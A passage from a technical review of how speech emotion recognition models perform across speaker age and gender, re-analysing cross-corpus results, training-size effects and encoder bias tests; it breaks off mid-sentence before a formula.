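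*Sentiment recognition of Italian elderly through domain adaptation on cross-corpus speech dataset* (Gasparini and Grossi, 2022) trained a model on the 85 CREMA-D actors under 60 to classify recordings as negative, neutral or positive. It tested the model on the six older CREMA-D actors and on EMOVO, a set of acted Italian recordings by six young adults. *SER_AMPEL* (Grossi and Gasparini, 2023) applied the English-trained model to film and television clips voiced by ten older Italian dubbing actors.

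| Test speakers | Language | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six CREMA-D actors aged 60 or over | English | 62% | 70% |
| Six EMOVO actors, mean age 27 | Italian | 35% | 57% |
| Ten dubbing actors, mean age 71 | Italian | 32% | 60% |

The model did much better on older English speakers than on young Italian ones, so the change of language and corpus hurt performance more than the change of age. Accuracy is a poor guide in these tests because four of CREMA-D's six emotions count as negative. A system that always answered "negative" would be right about two thirds of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 27%. The model's macro-F1 on the older English actors was higher than that, so it did recognise emotion in their speech.

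Gasparini and Grossi do not report how well the model recognised emotions in unfamiliar younger actors, so it is unknown whether it did as well with the older ones. They are cautious about the result. Only one of the six older actors is a woman, and professional actors in their sixties may not sound very different from younger colleagues. All of CREMA-D's actors also speak the same sentences, so the training data included every test sentence, spoken by other actors.

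Age may still hurt performance, even though the results for the two Italian groups differed little. Of the dubbing actors' clips, 89 were negative, 27 positive and 3 neutral. Always answering "negative" would give 75% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 29%, so the model's scores had little room to fall. The clips were also about three times as long as the training recordings.

Gasparini and Grossi tried two methods of adapting the model to older speakers by giving some training recordings more weight than others. Neither raised the score above 62%. When Grossi and Gasparini used the same methods with the dubbing actors, macro-F1 ranged from 30% to 36%.

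Grossi, Milella and colleagues later removed the language difference in *Are we all good actors?* by training a model on Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus. Its 431 volunteers recorded themselves acting out seven emotions on their own equipment, and only 18 of the 6,902 recordings come from people over 60. The model reached a macro-F1 of 39% on new volunteers and 18% on the older dubbing actors. It misclassified all 34 of the actors' angry clips, labelling about half of them as fear.

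This is a large drop within one language, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of age. The volunteers read short neutral sentences, and Grossi and colleagues kept only recordings in which most listeners heard the intended emotion. The dubbing actors performed scenes from sitcoms and films, often with great emphasis. Grossi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the exaggerated acting.

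Grossi and colleagues also tested the model on 57 recordings of natural conversation, with 28 speakers over 65 and 12 between 20 and 55. Macro-F1 was 26%, and the model labelled 64% of the joyful recordings as neutral. They suggest that changes in the ageing larynx may have made the vocal cues to emotion less distinct. That is plausible, but people of any age are also less expressive when chatting about a favourite song than when acting out joy. Separate scores for the younger speakers would have helped to distinguish these explanations, although 12 speakers is a small sample.

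### Teenagers and adults over 55

In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between age groups. They used the wav2vec 2.0 model that Wagner and colleagues had fine-tuned on English podcasts, rather than training their own, and asked 24 Danish speakers to make it register a chosen emotion. Half the speakers were aged 15 to 19 and half 55 to 82. Each person said "It is time to get ready" twice in English and twice in Danish for each of four emotions (happy, sad, angry and calm), which gave 384 recordings.

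Every emotion had a target position on the scales of valence and arousal. The error was the distance between the model's prediction $(V, A)$ and the target $(V^*, A^*)$:

$$d = \sqrt{(V - V^*)^2 + (A - A^*)^2}$$

Borre and colleagues compared the two groups with a t-test for each emotion in each language. None of the eight p-values was below 0.15. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean error, calculated here from their means and standard deviations. A positive difference means larger errors for the older group.

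| Language and emotion | Mean error, teenagers | Mean error, over-55s | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, angry | 0.504 | 0.590 | +0.09 | −0.08 to +0.25 |
| English, calm | 0.409 | 0.465 | +0.06 | −0.07 to +0.18 |
| English, happy | 0.472 | 0.527 | +0.06 | −0.12 to +0.23 |
| English, sad | 0.396 | 0.372 | −0.02 | −0.14 to +0.10 |
| Danish, angry | 0.472 | 0.435 | −0.04 | −0.18 to +0.11 |
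| Danish, calm | 0.492 | 0.470 | −0.02 | −0.12 to +0.08 |
| Danish, happy | 0.568 | 0.590 | +0.02 | −0.16 to +0.20 |
| Danish, sad | 0.285 | 0.372 | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.21 |

The intervals are wide. For angry English speech, the data are consistent with anything from the older group doing slightly better than the teenagers to its error rate being 50% higher. Errors are unlikely to double with age, given this sample, but a difference large enough to matter to users is still possible.

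A power calculation leads to the same conclusion. With 12 people in each group, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which in this study is roughly 0.2 on the distance scale, or more than 40% of the average error. The test would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would require 64 people per group. Borre and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of some robustness to age, but the test is too weak to support that.

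The model may also have been too inaccurate for an age difference to show. In the pilot study, the targets for happy, sad and angry were each 0.50 from the neutral midpoint of the scales, and the target for calm was 0.63 from it. If the main study used the same targets, a system that always predicted the midpoint would have had errors equal to these distances. The model's errors for happy and angry speech ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 in both age groups, so it was hardly better than always predicting the midpoint.

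Two quirks of the procedure add noise. The model placed silence in the "sad" region, so people who hesitated could score better on sadness. Several participants also laughed when they tried to sound angry, and the model classified the laughter as happiness.

The comparison does not show how well a model trained on one age group does on another, because this model was trained on podcast speakers, most of whom were presumably neither teenagers nor over 55. Equal errors could mean that the model works well for both groups or badly for both. The score also depends on acting ability, and one participant with acting experience did better than everyone else on all four emotions. If older adults performed emotions more clearly, that could hide a weakness in how the model handles their voices.

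### From adults to children

Children's voices differ physically from adults' more than adult voices change with age. Children's formants, for example, are spaced even more widely than women's. A model trained only on adults would have no examples of voices like these.

In *Empathetic Deep Learning* (2024), Lesyk, Arias Vergara and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to transfer emotion recognition from adults to children. They trained models on IEMOCAP's adult actors and tested them on the FAU Aibo corpus, which contains nine hours of German speech by 51 children aged 10 to 13 talking to Sony's robot dog (Steidl, *FAU Aibo Emotion Corpus*). The best F-score was 0.47.

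That number is weak evidence about the effect of age alone, because other things changed too. The language changed from English to German, and the speech changed from acted dialogue to spontaneous speech. The two corpora also label different sets of emotions, so Lesyk and colleagues had to match the adult emotions to the children's labels. A model trained on German adults giving orders to the same robot would be a much better comparison.

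They also trained separate models on IEMOCAP's men and women. Women's speech corresponded more to the children's high-arousal emotions, and men's to their low-arousal ones. This is surprising if pitch is the main cue, because a model that learned to associate high pitch with agitation from men's speech should classify children's high voices as agitated. The models evidently relied on more than absolute pitch, or the mismatch between the label sets affected the result.

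Even the children's ages are uncertain. *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about recordings, gives the age range in the same corpus as 6 to 10. That study sorts pitch into separate ranges for men and women, but uses a single set of ranges for the children on the grounds that they had not reached puberty. This assumption is less safe if the children were 10 to 13, because some of their voices may already have been changing.

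Work on other tasks suggests that the encoder is part of the problem. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes an earlier wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 4,300 hours of recordings made around English-learning children under five. That model did substantially better on child speech tasks than encoders pretrained on adult speech. If the same holds for emotion, training a new classifier head on labeled child speech would recover only part of the loss. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the children in those recordings were much younger than the ones in FAU Aibo.

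Other papers offer more predictions than test results. *Detecting Clinically Relevant Emotional Distress and Functional Impairment in Children and Adolescents*, a clinical study protocol, predicts that a model trained on adults will perform worse on children's speech. It also proposes dividing the training data by age and gender, because voices change so much between ages 6 and 18. *Speech emotion recognition in adults and children*, a review of research from 2014 to 2025, identifies key gaps in the work on children. It also finds very few studies, for any age group, of models that learn directly from the raw waveform, as self-supervised encoders do.

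### New recordings of older speakers

A better test across age groups needs data from more older speakers. Borre and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which only five of 92 AI datasets included anyone over 65. Several teams have since recorded or collected speech from older people, mostly for purposes other than emotion recognition.

*SeniorTalk* (2025) contains Mandarin conversations among 202 people aged 75 and over, far more speakers than the older groups in CREMA-D or TESS. For *WildElder*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected older people's Mandarin speech from online videos and annotated it with transcripts, age, gender and strength of accent. They designed it for speech recognition and for estimating speaker traits, so using it for emotion recognition would first require listeners to label the emotions. Both corpora could serve as unlabelled audio for adapting an encoder to older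 voices.

Two other corpora were designed to study emotion. SER_AMPEL includes 591 recordings of natural conversation with 81 older Italians, whose average age is 73, and 150 recordings of ten younger adults. The researchers questioned and recorded both groups in the same way, so this part of the corpus suits an age comparison better than BiMotion's Mandarin data does. But Grossi and Gasparini had not finished labelling it when they described it in 2023, and ten younger speakers would be a weak source group.

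For *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had several raters label the emotions in speech by people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers could use these labels to test how emotion recognisers perform for a group that care robots and monitoring systems are likely to be used with. But dementia can change speech in ways that healthy ageing does not, so a model may fail on these recordings because of the disease rather than the speakers' age. A test of age alone would need healthy speakers of the same age, recorded doing the same task.

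## Which direction of shift costs most

In both BiMotion and EM2LDL, the worst age-transfer scores came from models trained on older speakers and tested on younger ones. Li and colleagues concluded that transfer from younger to older speakers is the more robust direction. Only BiMotion has within-group baselines to check this against, and the direction with the larger performance drop depends on which baseline one uses.

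### The two drops in BiMotion

These drops are in points of weighted F1 and come from the scores that Cahyawijaya and colleagues published. The last column shows the drop from the source baseline as a share of that baseline.

| Language | Direction | Drop against the target baseline | Drop against the source baseline | Share of source baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Younger to older | 14.7 | 29.9 | 43% |
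| English | Older to younger | 42.6 | 27.4 | 50% |
| Mandarin | Younger to older | 30.3 | 70.3 | 72% |
| Mandarin | Older to younger | 82.4 | 42.4 | 74% |

Relative to the target baseline, performance drops much more from older to younger speakers than from younger to older in both languages. Relative to the source baseline, the drop is larger from younger to older, though by only 2.5 points in English. The proportional loss is again slightly larger from older to younger, because the models trained on older speakers had lower scores to begin with.

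Some algebra shows why the order changes. With y for younger and o for older speakers, the difference between the two target drops is

$$D_{\text{target}}(o \to y) - D_{\text{target}}(y \to o) = \bigl[P(y,y) + P(y,o)\bigr] - \bigl[P(o,o) + P(o,y)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the total score of the model trained on younger speakers over both test sets, and the second is the same total for the model trained on older speakers. Comparing target drops is therefore the same as comparing how good a training set each group supplied. In English the totals are 110.7 and 82.8, and in Mandarin 123.7 and 71.6.

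The difference between the source drops groups the same four scores by test set:

$$D_{\text{source}}(y \to o) - D_{\text{source}}(o \to y) = \bigl[P(y,y) + P(o,y)\bigr] - \bigl[P(o,o) + P(y,o)\bigr]$$

Adding up both models' scores on each group shows which group is easier to test on. The totals are 98.0 for younger speakers and 95.5 for older speakers in English, and 111.6 and 83.7 in Mandarin. BiMotion's younger speakers were therefore both the better training set and the easier test set, and each baseline reflects one of these advantages.

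#### What a developer should compare

If a company trained its English system on younger callers, the system would score about 30 points lower on older callers than in the company's own tests (the source drop). A new model trained only on older speakers would recover about 15 of those points (the target drop).

But the company would be unlikely to discard its original data. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained a model on both age groups, it scored 67.0 on older English speakers, compared with 40.4 for a model trained only on younger speakers. This gain of 26.6 points, from 1,464 extra recordings, is nearly twice the target drop. In Mandarin, 200 extra recordings raised the score from 26.7 to 59.9. Some of the English gain must come from the older TESS actress, whose voice is in both the training and test data. Even so, the gain is more relevant than either drop to a developer deciding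 whether to collect new recordings.

#### How far the baselines can be trusted

The drops for the English sources are too close to rank. In both age groups, at least 43% of the test recordings come from people who are also in the training data, so both baselines are inflated. If the younger baseline is inflated by 2.5 points more than the older one, the order reverses.

The Mandarin baseline for younger speakers, 97.0, has a bigger problem because it comes from the official ESD split, which tests the model on new sentences from speakers who are also in the training set. *End-to-end transfer learning for speaker-independent cross-language and cross-corpus speech emotion recognition* (2023) describes a simple remedy of merging each speaker's recordings and then assigning whole speakers to training, validation or test.

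The 97.0 would probably fall with a split like that. If the other scores stayed the same, it would have to fall below 69.1 to reverse the order of the source drops, and below 44.9 to reverse the order of the target drops. Both orders would probably hold, since the frozen wav2vec 2.0 model that Baah-Mensah and Owusu audited lost only about 7 points on EMO-DB, which also has ten speakers. But neither order is good evidence about age, because the two Mandarin groups come from different corpora.

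### How much training size explains

In all these comparisons, the older group has much less training data:

| Data | Younger recordings | Older recordings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMotion, English | 28,200 | 1,464 | 19 to 1 |
| BiMotion, Mandarin | 15,000 | 200 | 75 to 1 |
| EM2LDL | 3,220 | 778 | 4 to 1 |

A model trained on older speakers is therefore always trained on few recordings. If target drops are used to compare training sets, a group with a nineteenth of the data is likely to do worse.

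A learning curve gives a rough idea of how much accuracy depends on the amount of training data. In *Recognizing More Emotions with Less Data Using Self-supervised Transfer Learning* (2020), Boigne, Liyanage and Östrem trained a small classifier on features from wav2vec, the forerunner of wav2vec 2.0, using different amounts of IEMOCAP. Unweighted accuracy was 58.5% with 500 training recordings and 64.3% with the full training set of about 4,400. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of recordings, so each doubling added about 1.8 points.

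At that rate, 19 times as much data would add about 8 points and 75 times as much about 11. Averaged over the two test sets, BiMotion's younger training sets had an advantage of 13.9 points in English and 26.1 in Mandarin. Training size would explain somewhat more than half of the English asymmetry and somewhat less than half of the Mandarin one.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact shares, because the curve measures a different score on a different corpus. It may well understate the effect of training set size, since Boigne and colleagues trained only a small classifier, whereas Cahyawijaya and colleagues fine-tuned a large encoder, which is harder to do with 200 recordings. It could also overstate the effect, because it describes new speakers from the same corpus, and extra recordings of younger people may help less with older ones.

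#### A corpus with more older speech

French recordings offer a better test because the older group is the larger one. Fournier, Alisamir and colleagues (2024), in *THERADIA WoZ*, recorded 61 older people, nine of them with mild cognitive impairment. The participants did memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant, which an experimenter secretly controlled. Annotators rated 2,735 short sequences. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, repeated the procedure with 52 young adults (average age 21) and obtained 1,496 rated sequences. They trained models on each group alone and on both together, and kept the training and test speakers separate.

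Models did worse on the age group they weren't trained on, and the drop was about the same in both directions. The statistical analysis favoured no interaction between training strategy and test group by a factor of 15, so neither group was clearly the better training set. BiMotion's large asymmetry does not appear in this study, where the older group isn't short of data and both groups followed the same protocol.

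The older participants were also easier to predict in every condition. By the second formula above, the source drop should therefore be larger from older to younger, but BiMotion shows the opposite.

This is the best-controlled evidence so far on the direction of shift, but the models combined audio with video and a transcript, and the transcript was usually the most informative of the three. An audio-only comparison might give different results.

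Baseline differences also affect how to interpret the study's main conclusion. Fournier and colleagues report that predictions of labels such as "relaxed" and "frustrated" fell to chance level across age groups, while predictions of appraisal dimensions, which describe how a person seems to judge a situation (such as how unexpected it is or how well they can cope), stayed above chance. But their analysis also found very strong evidence that the change of age group worsened both kinds of prediction similarly. The label predictions started lower, with an average concordance correlation (CCC) of 0.25 within the young group, against 0.37 for the dimensions.

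#### Why size is not the whole answer

In EM2LDL, most encoders did better from male to female than from female to male, even though the men supplied only about a third as many recordings as the women. Training set size alone does not explain this result. If the smaller training set hurt the male-trained models, something else must have outweighed it, either better training speech from the men or easier test speech from the women.

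Experiments with equal amounts of data would help, but few exist. In 2018, Xu and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and found that mixed training worked better for women than training on women alone, which is hard to explain by the amount of data. But their experiment predates the common use of self-supervised encoders, and the published summary doesn't include male-to-female or female-to-male scores.

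The closest recent comparison is *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026). Researchers trained WavLM-based and random-forest classifiers on men only or women only, using half of the available data each time, and tested them on both sexes. Performance was lower overall than with training on both sexes, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Because detecting Parkinson's disease is a different task from recognizing emotion, this is at most a hint that gender asymmetries can be small when the training sets are equal in size.

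BiMotion could fairly easily test how much of the asymmetry in its own English data comes from the amount of training data. Researchers would first need to exclude TESS, which has only one actress per age group, leaving 765 recordings of older speakers. They could then train on random subsets of these, from 100 recordings to all 765, and on equally large subsets of the younger speakers' recordings. If the two learning curves for cross-age transfer were close together, most of the asymmetry would be due to quantity.

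### Does one group's speech cover a wider range?

Li and colleagues suggest that the age asymmetry arises because younger people's speech is more varied, which makes their emotions harder to predict. This is plausible, but they also suggest that women's more varied pitch makes their emotions easier to predict, so they use variety to explain opposite results.

Fournier and colleagues have a similar difficulty explaining their better results on older adults. In one place they attribute these results to more stable and consistent expression, but in their conclusion they suggest that older adults were more engaged in the exercises and so showed a richer range of emotion. The older participants did report more engagement and less fatigue in questionnaires, but that does not establish which explanation is right.

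An explanation that fits either result needs to be tested directly. Researchers could measure how widely each group's label distributions and encoder vectors spread, using the same number of speakers and recordings from each group. Neither study reports this. In BiMotion, adding the older English recordings raised the score on younger speakers by 5.2 points. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that younger speech already contains everything in older speech, though the gain may be partly noise.

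### Test difficulty, emotion mixes and young raters

Some groups are harder to test on whatever the training data. In EM2LDL, the labels alone could produce such a difference. Imagine a model that ignores the audio and always predicts the average label distribution of its source group a. If $p_n$ is the label distribution of recording $n$ in the target group b, and $\bar p_a$ and $\bar p_b$ are the group averages, the model's mean KL divergence is

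$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n D(p_n \,\|\, \bar p_a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n D(p_n \,\|\, \bar p_b) + D(\bar p_b \,\|\, \bar p_a)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the target group's recordings differ from one another, and it does not depend on the source group. The second measures how much the average mix of emotions differs between the groups. When the groups are fairly similar, the second term is almost the same in both directions. For example, with averages of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.0201 in one direction and 0.0204 in the other.

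Different emotion mixes would therefore hurt performance in both directions in EM2LDL but would explain little of the gap between them. A wider spread of labels among younger speakers could explain that gap, even if their voices were no harder to interpret. Anyone can calculate both terms from the public corpus without training a model.

BiMotion uses F1, so a difference in labels can lower scores in one direction only. If the corpora of older speakers lacked an emotion that those of younger speakers included, a model trained on older speakers and tested on younger ones would score zero on that emotion, with no matching penalty in the other direction.

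The training data can also affect which group appears harder to classify. Lin and colleagues found that gender gaps for individual emotions varied between corpora but followed a similar pattern across models, which suggests that the gaps depend more on the data than on the encoder. Women were the harder group in *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, where the training data was skewed towards men. On one test set, 45.8% of women and 50.4% of men had an unweighted average recall (UAR) above 50%, and on the other, 28.6% of women and 44.8% of men did. Women are therefore not always the easier group, as they were in EM2LDL.

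The raters' age is another possible cause. All 20 people who labelled EM2LDL were between 19 and 25, so they belonged to the younger group's generation. If they were worse at hearing emotion in older voices, the older group's labels would be noisier. That noise would weaken models trained on older speakers, but it would also lower the scores of models tested on them. The raters' age could explain the asymmetry only if the first effect was larger. Asking a few older listeners to relabel a sample of recordings from both groups would show whether the problem exists.

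### Is gender or age the larger shift?

Li and colleagues describe the effect of age as less dramatic than that of gender. Yet the highest KL divergence they quote for any gender or age test is for an age shift. It belongs to Whisper-Base, the only encoder for which they give exact scores in all four directions:

| Direction | Training recordings | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Older to younger | 778 | 1.159 |
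| Male to female | 1,022 | 1.045 |
| Younger to older | 3,220 | 0.964 |
| Female to male | 2,976 | 0.909 |

The two smallest training sets gave the two worst scores, as we would expect if training set size mattered a lot. But training on younger speakers and testing on older ones gave a worse score than training on female speakers and testing on male ones, despite slightly more training data. For this encoder, the age shift therefore seems to lower performance at least as much as the gender shift.

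Whisper-Base is a poor representative of the other encoders because it isn't self-supervised and its classifier may not have finished learning from the smaller groups. The large HuBERT and WavLM models performed similarly in both age directions, which may be what Li and colleagues mean. Performance could still drop sharply in both directions, but the size of the drop is unknown without within-group baselines.

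Differences in pitch give some reason to expect gender to matter more than age among adults. The typical pitch of men and women in their twenties differs by 99 hertz, while women's pitch falls by about 26 hertz over adult life and men's rises by about 13. A training set from one age group normally includes both men and women, so it covers most of the adult pitch range, but a training set from one gender does not. Speaking rate and voice quality also change with age, though, and could matter more in people over 75 than in EM2LDL's older group, which starts at 36.

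The drops in performance across age groups in BiMotion are much larger than any difference visible in EM2LDL's gender scores, but the two use different measures, and BiMotion's age groups also come from different corpora. A fair comparison would test both shifts in one corpus, with equal training sets. The French recordings come closest to allowing this. They include 40 healthy older women and 34 young women, enough to test age within one gender, but only 12 healthy older men and 18 young men, so a matched test of gender would have to be small.

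## Gaps that remain when every group is in the training data

A model trained on men and women of many ages can still recognise emotion better in some groups than in others. This happens more often than developers deliberately leaving a whole gender or age group out of the training data. The gender gap is usually small when averaged over all emotions, but it can be very large for a single emotion. Researchers disagree about how much of the gender gap comes from the labelled data and how much from the encoder. There is far less evidence about age gaps.

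### Gender gaps in 96 systems

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues trained 96 systems, pairing each of six corpora with each of 15 self-supervised encoders and a simple baseline, the energy in each frequency band. Four corpora contain acted speech: IEMOCAP, CREMA-D and MSP-IMPROV in English, and BIIC-NNIME in Mandarin. The other two are collections of podcasts, MSP-Podcast in English and BIIC-Podcast in Mandarin. All the systems used the same classifier head design.

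For each emotion $e$, the gap is the F1 score on women's speech minus the F1 score on men's:

$$d_e = F_{1,e}^{\text{women}} - F_{1,e}^{\text{men}}$$

A positive gap means the system does better on women. To summarise a whole corpus, Lin and colleagues average the sizes of the gaps and ignore their signs, so that a gap favouring women on one emotion cannot cancel a gap favouring men on another:

$$d_c = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} |d_e|$$

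On BIIC-Podcast, recognition scores for neutral speech were about 25 points higher for men than for women, while scores for happiness were about 29 points higher for women. These gaps largely cancelled out in macro-F1, where most encoders scored less than 3 points higher on women.

In most of the corpora, the models recognized emotion slightly better overall in women's speech than in men's, but in MSP-Podcast the direction of the gap depended on the encoder. Macro-F1 for women was 1.1 points higher than for men with the multilingual encoder XLS-R, equal with HuBERT, and 1.2 points lower with DeCoAR 2. Individual emotions still showed gaps. Scores for anger were roughly 8 to 10 points higher for women with most encoders, and scores for contempt were usually higher for men.

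The corpus affected the size of the gaps more than the encoder did. Averaged over the six corpora, $d_c$ ranged only from 4.9 to 6.3 points across the self-supervised encoders, but it was between 8.4 and 11.3 on BIIC-Podcast and between 2.7 and 4.2 on IEMOCAP. Lin and colleagues single out XLS-R and an encoder called Modified CPC as especially biased, though both are only about a point above the rest.

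A small gap can also be a sign of an inaccurate system. The frequency-band baseline had the smallest average gap, 2.7 points, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its low accuracy. The gap for disgust on BIIC-Podcast was 0.0 with all nine leading encoders, probably because the systems never recognised disgust in anyone.

### How much the emotion labels explain

Lin and colleagues suspected that the gaps come from differences in how often men and women express each emotion in the training data. They measured this by subtracting each emotion's share of men's speech from its share of women's. An emotion that makes up 10% of women's speech and 30% of men's gets −0.2. For each system, they correlated these differences with the F1 gaps for the same emotions. A positive correlation means women tend to score higher on the emotions that are more common in women's speech than in men's.

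All 96 correlations were positive, but each uses only one data point per emotion in the corpus. The last two columns of the table below, calculated for this report, give the correlation needed for statistical significance at the 5% level and the number of systems that reached it.

| Corpus | Emotions | Average correlation | Needed for significance | Systems reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 2 of 16 |
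| CREMA-D | 6 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 4 of 16 |
| IEMOCAP | 9 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 8 of 16 |
| BIIC-NNIME | 11 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 9 of 16 |
| BIIC-Podcast | 8 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0 of 16 |
| MSP-Podcast | 8 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 of 16 |

Only about a quarter of the correlations are significant on their own. The 16 systems for each corpus share the same labels and test recordings, so their agreement adds little evidence. The average correlation is positive in all six corpora, which is stronger evidence because it would happen by chance only one time in 64.

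Even a real correlation would not prove that the systems learned a bias, because F1 depends on how common an emotion is in the test data. Suppose a system detects 70% of happy recordings and wrongly labels 15% of the others as happy, for men and women alike. If half of the women's recordings are happy but only 15% of the men's are, its F1 is 0.76 for women and 0.55 for men, a gap of 21 points. An emotion that is more common among women in the training data is probably more common among women in the test data too, so this effect probably explains some of the correlation.

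*EMO-Debias*, the follow-up by Lin and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping the test data the same while skewing the gender mix of each emotion in the training data. With WavLM, increasing the skew from 1:1 to 1:40 widened the F1 gap from 0.08 to 0.13 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.07 to 0.12 on CREMA-D. Test frequencies cannot explain that increase, so the training labels do affect the gap.

Imbalances in the training data do not explain the whole gap, since gaps of 0.08 and 0.07 remained at a 1:1 ratio. Some of what remained is noise. The measure combines squared differences, so chance can only push it above zero, and one CREMA-D test set has only seven sad recordings of men.

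The anger gap on MSP-Podcast is harder to dismiss. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues describe anger as more common among the corpus's male speakers, and in their test data it makes up about 15% of both men's and women's recordings. If label frequency were the main cause, men should have the advantage on anger, but women do. Contempt is more common in women's speech, yet most encoders recognise it better in men's. The two studies may have used different releases of the corpus, but something other than label frequency seems to contribute to both gaps.

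### The embedding association test

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, looked for the source of bias in the encoders themselves. They adapted a test for text models, itself based on psychological tests of people's implicit associations, to measure whether an encoder places women's voices closer to pleasant-sounding speech than it places men's voices.

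The test needs four sets of recordings. Sets $X$ and $Y$ contain women and men reading the same paragraph, with 60 recordings of each. Sets $A$ and $B$ contain 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant recordings, in which six young actors say neutral sentences with different emotions. Each actor supplied the ten recordings that listeners had rated most pleasant and the ten they had rated least pleasant. The encoder turns every recording into a single vector by averaging over time within each layer and then adding up the layers. The association of a vector $w$ with pleasantness is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant set minus its average similarity to the unpleasant set:

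$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two groups of speakers:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

For example, if women's recordings have an average association of 0.03, men's have 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02, then $d$ is 1.0. Vectors that are very similar overall can still give a large effect, because $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by the spread between speakers.

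Slaughter and colleagues tested nine self-supervised models and seven versions of Whisper. Of these 16 models, 14 associated women's voices with pleasantness more than men's, and 15 associated younger voices with pleasantness more than older ones. The researchers ran the same test for accent, race, disability and synthetic speech, bringing the total to 96 tests. In 79 of these, the model favoured the same group that people favour in psychological tests.

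To test whether the associations carry over to emotion recognition, they trained classifier heads to predict valence from the actors' 1,800 recordings, then applied these systems to the same speakers as before. In 66 of the 96 tests (69%), the system predicted higher valence for the group that the encoder associated with pleasantness.

That is above 50%, but the encoders and emotion systems could agree more than half the time by chance, because the encoders favoured the expected group in 82% of tests. If the emotion systems had favoured it in 80%, with no link between an encoder's association and its system's predictions, the two would have agreed about 69% of the time. Both steps also used speech from the same six actors. If higher pitch happened to coincide with pleasantness in those recordings, women's voices would seem more pleasant in both steps.

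The actors' ages also complicate the age result. All of them were between 19 and 21, so every system tested on older voices had been trained to recognize emotion only from young adults' speech. The lower predicted valence for older people may therefore come from demographic shift rather than from an association in the encoder.

### Why Lin and colleagues found no link

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues applied the same association test to their 15 self-supervised encoders and found that all of them associated women's voices with pleasantness, with effect sizes from 0.29 to 1.77. Lin and colleagues then checked whether encoders with stronger associations also produced larger gender gaps. Their gap measure, $d_v$, adds the F1 gaps for positive emotions and subtracts those for negative ones, with surprise divided between the two. It is positive when women's advantage lies in positive emotions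 and men's in negative ones.

Lin and colleagues tried four sources of pleasant and unpleasant speech and two ways of combining layers on each of the six corpora. The 48 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56. With 15 encoders, a correlation is statistically significant if it is above about 0.51 or below about −0.51. Two of the positive correlations and two of the negative ones were significant. They conclude that bias in the encoder hardly carries over to emotion recognition, which contradicts Slaughter and colleagues.

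The two studies measured different things, so both results could be correct:

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Predicted valence | Gaps in F1 |
| Comparison | Direction of bias within each model | Size of bias across encoders |
| Groups | Six pairs, including gender and age | Gender only |
| Training data per system | 1,800 recordings | At least 4,000 recordings |

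A system can be strongly biased in its predictions and still show almost no gap in F1. For example, a test set might contain 100 recordings of men and 100 of women, with 20 happy recordings in each group. For men, the system finds 12 of the 20 happy recordings and wrongly labels 8 others as happy, so its F1 is 0.60. For women, it finds 16 of the 20 but wrongly labels 20 others as happy, so its F1 is 0.57. The F1 gap is only 3 points, even though the system labels 36 recordings of women as happy and only 20 recordings of men.

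Comparing encoders can also miss an effect they all share. If every encoder raised the predicted valence of women's voices by the same amount, encoder bias would carry over completely, but the correlation across encoders would not reveal it. With only fifteen encoders, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.7.

However, Slaughter and colleagues did not establish that their systems' predictions were wrong. They treat any difference between groups as bias because all the men and women read the same paragraph, but nobody rated how pleasant the readings sounded. If the women read more warmly, predicting higher valence for them would be correct. A better test would use recordings that listeners have rated, and report each group's average error in predicted valence and the gap in accuracy between groups.

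The Urdu results in *Learning More with Less* (2025) suggest that the encoder can affect the gender gap in ways the association test does not measure. A baseline model correctly classified 74% of women and 54% of men. After self-supervised training that contrasted different speakers, the figures were 41% and 73%, reversing the gap. A self-supervised method that did not contrast speakers gave 55% and 66%. However, men make up 86% of the Urdu dataset, so the women's scores come from few recordings. The study found no similar bias in its other datasets.

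Lin and colleagues also report that $d_v$ was higher in the Mandarin corpora than in the English ones. They interpret this as systems linking women's voices with positive emotion and men's with negative emotion. But there are only two Mandarin corpora, so the difference may not be due to language. On BIIC-Podcast, happiness is the only purely positive emotion, so its 29-point gap alone would make $d_v$ large.

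### Errors by sex and age on CREMA-D

A newer study, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, considered several traits at once. Its method, Weighted Attribute Fairness, estimates how much each trait contributes to a system's errors. Ogunnubi and colleagues fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and calculated a separate error for each recording and emotion. If $y$ is 1 when the emotion is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y$ is the probability the system gives it, the error is

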